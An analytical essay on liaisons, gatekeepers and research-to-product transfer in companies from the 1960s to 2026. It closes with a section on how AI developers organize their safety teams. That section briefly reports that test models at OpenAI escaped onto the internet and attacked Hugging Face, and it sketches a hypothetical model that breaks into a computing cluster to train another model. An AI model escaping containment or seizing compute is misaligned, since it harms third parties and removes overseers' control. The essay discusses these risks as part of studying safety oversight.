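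The management podcast Talking About Organizations places Lawrence and Lorsch in the contingency school, which holds that the best way to organize work depends on a company's circumstances. On this view, a company with a stable product may not need liaisons.

The book's evidence is thin relative to its influence. If performance and integration were unrelated, the two best-performing of six companies would still be the two best integrated one time in 15. Integration was also rated by managers, and those at profitable companies may view their relations with other departments more favorably. The contrast in linking methods rests on one successful company in each industry.

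In a 1967 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Lawrence and Lorsch described what made integrators effective. Colleagues listened to them because they knew the subject, whatever their formal rank. Their outlook lay between those of the departments they linked, so an integrator between research and sales could take seriously both a five-year program and this month's orders. They believed the company would reward them for the results of the whole product. They also brought disagreements into the open and worked through them, while less effective integrators smoothed things over or let one side force a decision. In personality tests, effective integrators showed a stronger need for friendly relations than less effective ones, but no stronger need for personal achievement.

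The list is demanding, and two of its items are hard to confer by appointment. A company can quickly change how it rewards an integrator, but it cannot make the production department respect an engineer by appointing him or her to the role.

### From a telephone call to two bosses

In *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973), the organization theorist Jay Galbraith put the possible links between departments in order. He reasoned that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people must exchange while doing it. Departments making a familiar product can follow a plan, but those making something new keep running into questions the plan doesn't cover. Each step in the table lets departments settle more of these questions without sending them up to senior management, and each generally takes more resources than the one above it.

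| Link | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Direct contact | Lets two managers with a shared problem settle it themselves |
| Liaison role | Names someone to handle regular business between two departments |
| Task force | Brings people from several departments together until they solve one problem |
| Team | Keeps such a group permanently for problems that recur |
| Integrating role | Makes someone responsible for the joint result, without authority over the departments' staff |
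| Managerial linking role | Gives that person formal power too, such as a say over budgets |
| Matrix structure | Gives some employees two bosses, one for their specialty and one for the product |

Galbraith advised going only as far down the list as the task requires. A liaison is near the top because the job may take only part of one person's week. If two departments constantly argue about priorities, a liaison may report the argument accurately to both but have no way to end it.

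This ordering is useful for choosing a link, but it mainly concerns departments that already depend on each other. A plastics company can sell a new resin only if its factory can make it, so sales and production have to reach some agreement, and an integrator helps them reach a better one. A product group, however, can usually ignore a research result, so a liaison must first persuade the group to want it. The success of integrators in Lawrence and Lorsch's companies is therefore weak evidence that liaisons raise the transfer rate.

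### Pilkington makes gatekeepers official

The British glassmaker Pilkington took the idea for its technical communications system from Allen's research on gatekeepers. Yates (1970), in *The PILKINGTON TECHNICAL COMMUNICATIONS SYSTEM*, described the scheme. The company's Technical Communications Centre ran it, and it was meant to give every member of staff a clearly defined and easily accessible way to get technical information. Yates believed that Pilkington was the first organization to try to formalize the gatekeeper's role.

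Yates defined a gatekeeper as someone colleagues usually consult first for information, regardless of what other sources are available. The term later came to mean someone who also has contacts outside the organization, which Yates's definition does not require. This difference may not have mattered much at Pilkington, because a technical communications center could supply outside information for the gatekeepers to pass on.

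The definition also implies that a gatekeeper has the role before the company recognizes it. If Pilkington chose people by this test, it was making an existing habit official, which is easier than getting colleagues to start consulting an engineer.

Officially recognizing gatekeepers could help people who do not already know whom to ask, such as newcomers and people in other buildings. It might also make asking less embarrassing. Engineers in Allen's research avoided questions that exposed their ignorance, but they would expose less by asking someone whose job is to answer. Katz and Tushman feared the opposite, that people would hide their mistakes from a gatekeeper with an official role. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the gatekeeper also helps decide people's pay and promotion.

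Yates credited Allen with showing that gatekeepers were the major means by which information flowed within an organization. This claim went beyond the 1970 evidence, because Allen and Cohen had not measured how much of a laboratory's information passed through the people whom colleagues consulted most. Pilkington's aim also differed from what a research manager would mean by transfer. An engineer who can quickly find out an alloy's melting point has been well served, even if the company's product groups never adopt anything from its research laboratory.

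Information specialists were meanwhile debating a similar job, the information broker. Some librarians thought this was only a new name for what they already did. Wilkin (1974), in *Some comments on the Information Broker and the Technological Gatekeeper*, set out the other view, that a broker resembled a gatekeeper because she belonged full-time to the group she served and took part in its normal assignments. Today she would be called "embedded", a term also used for AI safety staff and other specialists. Sharing the group's work gives a broker a chance to earn the standing that a visiting liaison lacks, and to hear about a problem before anyone has formulated it as a question.

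### Appointees who adopted but did not spread

By around 1990, more companies were formally assigning technical staff to act as gatekeepers. Nochur and Allen (1992), in *Do nominated boundary spanners become effective technological gatekeepers?*, examined a major company's attempt to use such appointments to bring technologies from its corporate research center into its operating units. They looked at adoption, which is much closer to transfer than the managers' ratings of projects used in some earlier studies.

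The first step of the gatekeeper's job, learning from the research center, went well. The appointees had more contact with the center and were more likely to adopt its new technologies themselves. But Nochur and Allen found that the appointees were not effective at the second step, getting other people in the operating unit to use those technologies, and judged the attempt only partially successful.

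How much this failure matters depends on the technology. If the research center develops a better way to control a furnace, and the appointee is the engineer who runs that furnace, one adopter is enough, because everything the furnace produces benefits. But if the center develops a program for calculating stresses that all 40 of the unit's design engineers could use, and only the appointee adopts it, the other 39 go on working as before.

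A transfer rate could hide this difference. Suppose the center completes 20 such programs, and appointees adopt eight of them but nobody else uses any. If the company counts a technology as transferred once anyone in an operating unit uses it, the transfer rate is 40 percent and the liaison scheme looks very successful. If the company requires half of a unit's engineers to use the program, the rate is zero. For a tool that individuals choose to use, the company needs to count users as well as projects.

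Even the encouraging first step may owe less to the appointments than it seems. A manager looking for someone to deal with the research center would sensibly pick an engineer who already knew people there and liked trying their inventions. That engineer would have had more contact and adopted more even without a formal role. Appointees also have an extra reason to adopt a new technology, since using it shows that they are doing the job. Researchers could test the effect of the appointment itself by checking how much contact the same people had before it, or by choosing appointees at random from a list of equally suitable engineers.

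If managers appointed liaisons mainly in units that had been slow to use the center's work, that choice could make the second result look worse than it was.

### Why colleagues did not follow

The trouble seems to have arisen between the appointees and the rest of their units. The appointees had access to the research center, so a lack of contact with it was not the main obstacle. They also adopted its technologies, so at least some of these were understandable and usable outside the center.

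The appointees may have lacked the technical standing of natural gatekeepers. A busy engineer is more likely to try a new program after a respected neighbor mentions that it saved two days than after an appointee sends round a memo about it. If this explanation is right, engineers would rarely have consulted the appointees about anything, though they might have done so more often as the appointees became better known.

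Perhaps the company chose the wrong people. Contact with a research center is easy for a manager to notice and seems an obvious qualification, but it is a poor guide to contact within the unit. In Katz and Tushman's laboratory, the top fifth for outside conversations would have been about 69 people, only 20 of whom were gatekeepers. A manager who picked one of the 69 at random would have chosen someone who was not a gatekeeper about seven times in ten. These figures concerned contacts outside the company, so the odds may be different for contact with a corporate research center, but the mistake would be just as easy to make. If this explanation is right, the few appointees whom colleagues already consulted should have spread the technologies well, while the rest did not.

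A third explanation is that the job came without enough time or authority. An engineer with 40 colleagues and half a day a week for liaison can give each colleague at most six minutes a week, and less after time spent with the research center. Teaching one colleague to use a new program could easily take a day. The appointee may also have no budget for training and no right to delay other work. Even a popular engineer would fail under these conditions. If this explanation is right, appointees with more time should have done better than equally well-connected ones with less.

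All of these explanations fit the three results that Nochur and Allen reported, on contact, the appointees' own adoption and adoption by colleagues. Another possible explanation is that the technologies suited the appointees' work better than other people's. Engineers in one operating unit can have quite different tasks, and appointees may have looked for things at the center that solved their own problems. Separating these explanations would require data on whom people consulted before the appointments, how many hours each appointee had, and which colleagues could have used each technology.

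The remedies conflict, so the right one depends on the cause. If the liaison lacks authority, the remedy from Galbraith's list is to appoint someone with a say over budgets instead. But Lawrence and Lorsch's effective integrators got their way through knowledge, and engineers who are ordered to use a program may comply without using it much. Giving the liaison more time is safer, because under almost every explanation except unsuitable technology, the liaison still has to persuade and teach. It is also the hardest remedy on the operating unit, because the person it gives up for two days a week is supposed to be one of its best engineers.

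### Backing the gatekeepers a company already has

According to Allen's slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, management cannot create gatekeepers. If so, a company could instead find the people whom colleagues already consult, and give them time, travel money and early news of the research center's work. These people would already be good at the second step, where the appointees failed.

A company could identify gatekeepers by asking employees whom they consult, as Allen and Cohen did, without logging communication for weeks. This is probably better than asking the manager, who may not see the conversations and may confuse the engineer who speaks most at meetings with the one whom others trust. Taylor's five-year study also suggests that the answers would not go out of date immediately.

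The policy has a weakness that Allen's research does not resolve. Natural gatekeepers are called that because of their contacts with suppliers or engineers outside the company, and they may know nobody at the corporate research center. They may also have good reasons to ignore it. An engineer whose judgment colleagues trust could look at the center's latest program, decide that it is not worth learning, and tell everyone so. That might be good for the company, because it would keep 40 people from wasting a week, but it would lower the transfer rate.

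No published trial seems to compare supported natural gatekeepers with ordinary appointees, or with no liaison at all. Pilkington's definition came close to a policy of supporting natural gatekeepers, but Yates's article appeared too early to follow its effects for long. Formal schemes also remained too rare to produce much evidence without a trial. In *Implementation of a gatekeeper structure for business and technology intelligence*, Vischer, Boutellier and Breitenmoser (2010) proposed such a scheme to help small and medium-sized companies monitor markets and technology. They noted, forty years after Pilkington's attempt, that efforts to formalize these informal networks had been rare.

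## Gatekeepers and mixed research teams in the web era, 1993–2022

Engineers in the laboratories Allen studied relied on gatekeepers partly because outside information was hard to get. By the 2000s, they could find a supplier's data sheet or a university working paper online in minutes, and some scholars expected the gatekeeper to become unnecessary. Companies were also having researchers work jointly with product groups, which reduced the need for a gatekeeper or liaison to connect them.

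### Splitting the gatekeeper's job

In *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D*, Whelan, Teigland and colleagues (2010) looked for gatekeepers in the Irish subsidiary of an American maker of medical devices. Its 76-member research and development group worked on products such as stents. In early 2008, 70 members completed an online questionnaire. They named the colleagues with whom they discussed technical issues at least once a week, and reported how often they used the internet, academic publications and personal contacts outside the company. The researchers counted a link between two members only if both reported it. They then interviewed 11 members of the group.

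Like Katz and Tushman, Whelan and colleagues defined gatekeepers as people in the top fifth for both inside and outside communication. Only four people qualified. Another ten, called external stars, were in the top fifth only for outside information, and ten more, the internal stars, only for contact with colleagues. Whelan and colleagues concluded that two people could now share the work that Allen's gatekeeper had done alone.

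The interviews suggest that an external star, often a specialist with a recent doctorate, searched the web for new developments and checked whether they were real. This left little time for talking to colleagues. One external star passed anything she could not use to an internal star, a well-connected colleague who knew what everyone was working on. The internal star then emailed the few people who might want the information, with two or three sentences on why it mattered to them. Many engineers saw only the first lines of a message before deciding whether to delete it. Anyone who was interested came back to discuss it face to face.

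The internal star could also see a use that the finder had missed. One engineer learned of a plastic used in toothpaste containers and hoped it would make catheters more flexible, but none of the prototypes worked. A colleague with broad knowledge of the group's projects noticed an unusual technique in one of them and suggested using it to crimp stents, which led to a patent application.

Whelan and colleagues found much the same division in two other Irish groups. *Analyzing R&D Knowledge Flows In The Flat World* (Whelan, Donnellan and Golden, 2009) describes a smaller medical-device group, which they had studied first. *Digitising the R&D social network* (Whelan, Golden and Donnellan, 2013) describes a group that developed software for customer call centers.

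| Group | Replies | Gatekeepers | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller medical-device group, 2007 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Medical-device subsidiary, 2008 | 70 | 4 | 6% |
| Call-center software group, 2008 | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Katz and Tushman's laboratory, 1970s | 345 | 20 | 6% |

The last row counts against the idea that the web split the role. Whelan and colleagues compared their groups with Allen's early research, in which, by their account, almost 20 percent of the staff were gatekeepers. But Katz and Tushman had used the same top-fifth test decades before, and gatekeepers were about as rare in their laboratory as in Whelan and colleagues' groups. The measures differ, because Katz and Tushman counted only conversations, while a person in the Irish study could become an external star just by reading websites. Even so, the counts give little reason to think that gatekeepers had become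 scarcer.

In the software group, 11 of the 12 external stars had fewer inside contacts than average. This is weaker evidence of specialization than it looks, because the definition of an external star already excludes the people with the most inside contacts. A few very well-connected people also raise the average, so perhaps 60 percent of the group fell below it. If so, and with the best-connected people excluded, chance alone would put at least 11 of the 12 below average about 16 percent of the time.

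The interviews are better evidence, since people on both sides of a handover described it. They show that two people can do the job together, but not that this had become more common since the 1970s. The web, however, clearly changed where the information came from. In the medical-device subsidiary, 79 percent of external stars used the internet daily for outside information, while only 21 percent consulted an outside contact daily.

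None of the three studies measured whether splitting the role improved a group's results, and a survey of research and development staff gives some reason for caution. *Making a marriage of materials* (ter Wal, Criscuolo and Salter, 2017) found that searching outside was more valuable when the same person also worked on assimilating the knowledge, meaning understanding it and fitting it to what the company already knew. Getting colleagues to use new knowledge was also more valuable for people who did some of this assimilation. A company that splits the role should therefore probably have both people work on assimilation, rather than have the external star only forward links, which the web has made easy.

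### Beyond the first-line supervisor

Most gatekeepers in Katz and Tushman's laboratory were project supervisors. Ettlie and Elsenbach (2007) drew on three studies conducted over 15 years and found that the role no longer depended mainly on first-line supervisors. They now shared it with more senior research managers, including vice-presidents, and with ordinary engineers and research staff. The change was especially strong in small and medium-sized companies.

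These studies examined where successful ideas for new products and services came from, not who talked to whom. A vice-president may supply a good idea without being someone engineers consult every week. Because the studies covered only successful ideas, the results cannot show whether ideas from vice-presidents or from engineers were more likely to succeed.

The network data from the medical-device subsidiary support the same conclusion. Technicians were seldom stars of any kind, but a star was as likely to be an engineer as a senior manager. Of the three gatekeepers whom Whelan and colleagues interviewed, two were engineers and one was a senior engineer.

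Information can be lost when a company still relies on supervisors to pass it on. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creating Employee Networks That Deliver Open Innovation* describes a call-center software company that lost a major contract to a rival with better voice recognition. Almost a year earlier, one of the company's own engineers had found the same technology in a working paper on a university website and immediately told her team leader, but nothing came of it. A later map of the company's network showed that the team leader was at its edge and lacked the contacts needed to get a project started.

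The company can easily pick out the missed idea after losing the contract. But its engineers had probably also passed along dozens of ideas that it was right to ignore, and better-connected team leaders would have spread those too.

### Bell Labs looks sideways

The web helped engineers find outside knowledge, but it did not make product groups adopt their own company's research. Arno Penzias, the head of research at Bell Labs, tried to address that problem by changing the daily work of researchers and their managers. In July 1990 he told the research staff that the era of university-style research was over, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991). AT&T had lost its local telephone monopoly in 1984, and with it much of the secure income that had paid for such research.

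Each of the 15 research directors became the contact for one of AT&T's business units. They were appointed liaisons, much like the relationship managers IBM introduced after its 1992 loss. In a passage from his book *Harmony* that Wright reproduces, Penzias says that managers who had spent their time looking up and down the hierarchy now mostly looked "sideways". They made sure that a business unit's needs got attention and that researchers could meet potential customers for their work.

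Penzias found first-level managers the hardest to change. They had been researchers themselves and pushed for the best research as they understood it. One department built the world's most powerful laser diode and won a best-paper award at a major conference. AT&T's lightwave business wanted more powerful lasers, but it might have given up some power for one that suited its existing fabrication methods. The department had treated the task as one that physicists anywhere could judge, although it depended on knowing what a particular factory could make.

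MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* also reports that about half the researchers worked full-time with other parts of AT&T, the same proportion Penzias gave, and explains the arrangement. Either a research group or a business unit could propose a joint project, and both supplied staff. The largest projects had up to 50 people. Each project had milestones and a timetable, and researchers sometimes transferred temporarily to the business unit to help launch the product. For the most promising ideas, Bell Labs tripled the staff and tried to halve the usual three years to market.

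MIT Technology Review credits these projects with many lucrative products, including a low-power signal-processing chip and advances in fiber optics. It does not report how many joint projects failed, or what share of earlier research the business units had adopted. In 1991, Physics Today judged it too soon to tell whether the reorganization had improved transfer. A chip developer at the Allentown branch told the magazine that researchers were "much more anxious to work with us" than before the breakup of the telephone monopoly. This account is useful because it comes from the receiving side, but the developer attributed the change to money, as managers were urging researchers to find extra funding, including from inside the company.

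The drawbacks were easier to see. Morale fell, and scores of experienced researchers left in the early 1990s. So many went to the University of California, Santa Barbara, that those who stayed called it Bell Labs West. C. Kumar N. Patel, who ran materials research, said that business units asked about their needs would describe their wants, which reflected "yesterday's needs". Researchers who work only on what a business unit requests may have a high transfer rate but little to offer when the technology changes.

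Bell Labs later shrank to about 600 researchers, half the number in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks*. Lucent, which had taken over most of Bell Labs when AT&T split in 1996, was itself shrinking, so the decline does not show whether joint projects worked.

### Google's hybrid model

Google went further and tried to avoid creating the gap. In *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012) describe a company where a single team typically explored a research idea, wrote the software and helped run the resulting service. Researchers wrote production code, or something close to it, from the first day. They rarely built elaborate prototypes, which would have delayed the launch. Staff moved between research and engineering projects as needs changed, and most projects kept some people from research through to the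 product.

Google had a research group, but it also ran large production systems. Spector and colleagues list five ways research and products came together.

| Where the research began | What happened next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Solving the team's own problem produced a new research result | MapReduce, a system for processing data on many computers |
| Research group | The group built and ran the service itself | Google Translate, Voice Search |
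| Research group | Product engineers adopted the technique | Audio and video fingerprinting at YouTube |
| Research group and engineering team together | The engineering team used the result | Algorithms for selecting advertisements |
| Engineering team | The work moved to the research group for more time or resources | YouTube recommendations |

Google's products made this easier because a small team could build on the company's existing computing services and test a new feature on real users. Western Electric, by contrast, had to equip a factory before it could sell a new transistor, and the device's inventors did not know how to run the factory.

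Spector and colleagues say they aimed to minimize or even eliminate the traditional process of technology transfer. If that succeeds, the transfer rate stops being a useful measure. Suppose a separate laboratory completes 20 projects and product groups adopt eight, for a rate of 40 percent. A hybrid team tries the same 20 ideas, drops 12 along the way and launches the other eight without handing anything over. If its company counts only launched work as completed, the team's rate is 100 percent, even though both companies got eight results into use. A fair comparison would have to count every idea from the start, along with what it cost.

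Welsh (2012), in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, a blog post about the article, agrees that the model gets research into products quickly. Welsh is hardly independent, since Spector and colleagues thank Welsh in their acknowledgments. Their article gives no launch rates or times and does not compare Google with other companies.

They acknowledge that the model probably favors incremental research and that people close to daily product work can easily miss new developments elsewhere. They compare their method to hill-climbing, in which a climber always steps upward. This works well when progress comes in small steps, but the climber can end up on a low hill with a mountain across the valley. Google tried to divide long projects into shorter pieces with measurable results. It also took on some long projects that it could not fully divide, and was willing to change course if they were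 failing, as it did with Google Health.

To keep in touch with outside research, Google brought in visiting professors and interns and gave research awards to faculty. These visitors did some of the work of gatekeepers. Spector and colleagues also cite the company's self-driving car project as proof that it supported more radical work. One project shows that the model allowed long-term research, but not how much of it the model crowded out.

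Penzias ran research at Bell Labs, and Spector and Norvig managed it at Google. Managers know how their organizations are supposed to work, but they also have good reason to describe reforms they led as successful. Their accounts are most believable where they admit a drawback or describe something outsiders could check, such as who ran Google Translate.

### When a boundary spanner gets in the way

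A person placed between two groups can also obstruct transfer. In *KTP Associates*, Wen, Finniear and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in Britain's Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, which bring university expertise into companies. Each partnership has an academic, a company supervisor and an associate who works in the company and links the two. An adviser monitors the project for the government. The researchers, from Swansea and Liverpool John Moores universities, interviewed 30 people from partnerships on management: 11 academics, nine company supervisors, seven associates and three advisers.

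Some associates brought everyone together and earned their trust, while others hindered the work. A company supervisor could give an associate authority to manage changes, which often helped, but an associate with too much control might treat the project as their own. One academic said that the associate heard only what she wanted to hear and tried to assign tasks to the academics, and the academic withheld knowledge in response.

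Career worries also caused trouble. One associate considered quitting because he or she saw no personal benefit in the project, and another left after 12 months for a university job, leaving the project unfinished. Others felt like outsiders because they worked in a company that did not employ them, and its staff could brush them off by saying they were busy. One of these associates avoided conversations and sent so much email that the academic could not keep up.

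Wen and colleagues argue that these roles can change. An outsider whose supervisor makes introductions early on may become a good link, while a committed associate who gets no recognition may withdraw. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not follow associates over time or measure how much knowledge the companies used. Several of the complaints also came from academics, who may be inclined to blame the associate rather than the research when a project goes badly.

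A university and a company want different things from a joint project, and nobody has authority over both. Within a single company, a senior manager can settle a dispute over priorities, assign engineers to take over the work and promote the liaison for the result. But some of the associates' troubles could still occur there. A researcher on loan to a product group may work among people who are too busy to talk, while a manager in another building decides on the researcher's next promotion. And if a liaison is the only channel between two groups, neither can tell what the liaison has left out. A few direct contacts between the groups would be a simple safeguard.

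Studies of links between units of the same organization have also had mixed results. According to *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, boundary spanners can either help or inhibit the flow of knowledge, and the wider network around them matters. *Which employees help different business units learn from each other*, from the Journal of Management Studies, describes a study of 457 engineers in one engineering firm. The study examined why some boundary spanners help their whole unit learn while others improve only their own work. Nochur and Allen's appointees had mostly improved only their own work. The more effective engineers stood out for being proactive and for knowing who knows what, which the study calls meta-knowledge.

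One case in the MIT Sloan Management Review article illustrates the difference. At a European electronics company whose units tended to hoard their knowledge, an engineer in the transportation unit went to a lunch where another unit was showing its radio tags to clients. The engineer saw that the tags could track luggage on the airport conveyor belts that the engineer's unit made, but lacked the influence to start a project. A colleague with that influence took up the idea, and the tracking service helped the company win a contract with a major airport.

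## Where AI developers have placed their safety teams, 2019–2026

Safety researchers at AI developers look for ways to stop a model from deceiving its users or helping with dangerous requests. In this section, "product group" means the people who train and release the model, even where the company calls them researchers. At OpenAI, the research organization builds the models, so moving safety staff "into research" brings them closer to the product group.

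Developers have used four main arrangements, often several at once.

| Arrangement | Where the safety staff work | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety research team | In their own group, with their own manager | They can study problems that are years away | A busy training team may ignore the results |
| Safety staff inside model-building teams | With the people who train the model, often under the same manager | They can change a model during training | They may have to oppose their own manager's release date |
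| Central team with appointed contacts | In one central group, with a named contact in each model team | A few specialists can cover many teams | The contacts may lack time and standing |
| Policy or compliance unit | Outside the technical organization, near lawyers and policy staff | One set of rules can cover the whole company | They may hear about problems late |

The appointed contacts are the nearest equivalent to the liaisons in Nochur and Allen's study, who adopted new technologies but rarely persuaded their colleagues to adopt them. Safety contacts have a harder job, because they may also have to tell colleagues that their model is not ready to release.

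### Advice without authority

Before developers had large teams working on the dangers of advanced AI, technology companies employed "responsible AI" staff to look for unfair or harmful results in their products. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations and found that companies mostly acted when outsiders such as journalists or regulators pushed them. Responsibility for the work was often unclear, so some of it was no one's job, and employees' incentives could conflict with the company's stated principles.

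Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about two dozen people, including staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These staff struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. Their work was hard to express in the metrics those companies rewarded, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds.

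Being close to a product team did not solve this. Suppose a reviewer wants a month of extra testing three weeks before a launch. If the reviewer cannot delay the launch, they must persuade a product manager whose own evaluation depends on launching. A reviewer who objects every time may stop being invited to planning meetings and then learn about the next problem later.

Both studies relied mainly on practitioners' accounts of their own work. Product managers might have described some of the disputes as sensible decisions about minor risks. Neither study measured what share of the staff's recommendations a product group adopted. The finding about reorganizations is easier to accept because it does not depend on who was right in any dispute. It also fits older evidence that new technical staff needed about two years to join a laboratory's communication network, which is longer than OpenAI's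 safety teams have usually had.

### OpenAI's separate teams, 2023–2026

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a separate research team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. According to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (Miao, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to the work and aimed for a breakthrough within four years.

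The team lasted ten months. Both leaders left in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Leike also said that computing power and other resources had gone to product teams.

This is one side of a dispute, but it points to a weakness of separate teams that Bell Labs largely avoided. AT&T funded research at Bell Labs directly, and a chemist there could run an experiment without the factory's equipment. Safety researchers at an AI developer need the same scarce chips as the people who train and run its products. A separate manager does little to protect them if they have to compete for those chips every week.

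Fortune (2024) published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. OpenAI told Fortune that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The figures are one former employee's estimate, and people may have left for various reasons.

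OpenAI created its next team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Its job seems to have been different from Superalignment's, though Miao treats it as that team's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes seven employees who were to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That is much broader than inventing a training method, and it would be hard to tell whether a model-building team had adopted the result.

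In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded this team too, after about 17 months, and transferred its staff to other teams. Achiam became the company's chief futurist. Safety staff who move to other teams are embedded specialists only if their new job is safety work, such as testing a training team's model for deception. Those who take whatever work is most urgent become ordinary members of the team, though perhaps readier than most to raise a concern.

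### Merging safety with research

OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Zeff, who saw the memo, wrote in *Wired* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would replace him as interim head and report to Glaese.

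Chen's stated reason was coordination. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so safety staff had less time to work with other teams on each one. In a statement to *Wired*, Chen said that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

This reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a safety team first sees a model two weeks before release, it can recommend a filter or a delay, but it can hardly recommend different training. A safety researcher who attends the meetings where the training is planned can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. Similarly, an engineer in the older laboratories who knew the factory's limits was most useful before the design was fixed.

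Morton's warning against joining two groups by both organization and location suggests that the merger could interrupt long safety projects. If one manager is responsible for both research and safety, a safety researcher on a two-year project is an obvious person to borrow when the next model has a fault. The shorter release intervals that Chen cited as a reason for the merger make such interruptions more frequent.

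Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. The repetition could mean that the earlier arrangement did not last, or that managers keep returning to it because the alternatives work worse.

Several experienced people left around the same time. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The departures do not show that the merger was a mistake, because some of them may already have been planned. But each of these people knew which engineer to call about a particular problem, and reorganizing teams does not replace those contacts.

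### Whether OpenAI still had a Preparedness team

The next dispute concerned Preparedness, the team OpenAI had set up in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks. Under the original plan, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, the team would test the limits of the most capable models' abilities and combine the results into reports. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company would review the reports and send them to leadership and the board at the same time.

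In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI called the change streamlining. It came weeks after models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

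OpenAI denied the report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. Constantin had published the story without asking OpenAI for comment and later acknowledged the mistake. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

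Both sides describe specialists in separate subjects, and the *Financial Times* did not report that the work had stopped. The two sides disagree about whether people who work in different places and report to the same executive are still a team. The answer affects who notices risks that span more than one subject.

The cybersecurity lead might find that a model is moderately good at breaking into computers, while the self-improvement lead finds that it is moderately good at running AI experiments without help. Neither result seems alarming alone, but together they might mean that the model could break into a computing cluster and use it to train another model. In a single team, the person responsible for writing the combined report should notice this. With separate leads, it depends on whether Jain or the Safety Advisory Group puts the two results together, and a head of safety has many other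 things to do.

OpenAI could largely settle the question by naming the person who writes the combined assessment and saying how much of their time it takes. If somebody has that job and the authority to ask all the leads for results, the company has kept the most important part of a Preparedness team, regardless of its organization chart.

### Google's responsibility team

Whereas OpenAI moved safety staff closer to the people who build its models, Google was to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and into its global affairs organization. The transfer was due in early September 2026 as part of a wider reorganization. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) noted that it would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work.

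Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported a fear that the team would also lose access.

There is a reasonable argument for such a move. Google puts AI into many products, and a team outside the laboratory can apply the same rules to all of them. Staff in global affairs already deal with governments, which increasingly ask how a company tests its models. A team that does not report to the head of the laboratory should also find it easier to criticize the laboratory's work.

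The concern about access is still serious. Someone who works beside the training team may hear over lunch that a half-trained model has begun finding flaws in software, while a colleague in another organization may not learn of it until a scheduled review two months later. The research on distance and divisional boundaries suggests that such informal conversations will become rare unless the company does something to maintain them, such as leaving some of the 90 people at their old desks.

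Whether the team becomes less independent depends on whom it needs to be independent from. In the laboratory, the main pressure is to release the model on time. In global affairs, it may be to avoid embarrassing the company or weakening its position with a government. A reviewer could therefore become freer to criticize a model inside the company and less free to put the criticism in writing. Staff who report to neither laboratory nor global affairs executives would avoid both pressures, but they would need another way to find out what the laboratory is doing.

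### Technical safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind organizes its technical safety work differently. Miao describes an AI safety and alignment division that includes an AGI safety team under Rohin Shah and a Gemini Safety team. Shah's team studies the more severe harms that advanced AI could cause rather than patching current products. Gemini Safety handles safety training for the current versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

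Google's arrangement resembles the old division between a central laboratory and a branch laboratory in a factory. Researchers can work on long-term problems while colleagues in the same division work on the model about to be released. If Shah's team develops a promising method, it can take the method to people who share its aims and much of its vocabulary, and who already know how Gemini is trained.

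Gemini Safety works on one part of a large training effort, and other teams work on making the model better at programming or mathematics. If a safety method slows training or makes the model worse at programming, those teams also have to agree to it. The division's structure makes the first handover easier but does not guarantee their agreement.

Leike set up and leads Alignment Science, a research team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It works on many of the problems that Superalignment studied at OpenAI, so Leike in effect rebuilt that team at another company. In January 2026, Andrea Vallone left OpenAI to join Alignment Science and work on fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior, including how Claude acts in unfamiliar situations.

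Arthur Conmy, who had studied the internal workings of models at Google DeepMind, moved to Anthropic in June to work on aligning models during training. Moves between rival companies are not rotation, since no company plans both the departure and the arrival, but researchers may still bring unwritten know-how with them. A researcher who has seen a method fail at one developer can help another avoid repeating the failure, as far as confidentiality allows.

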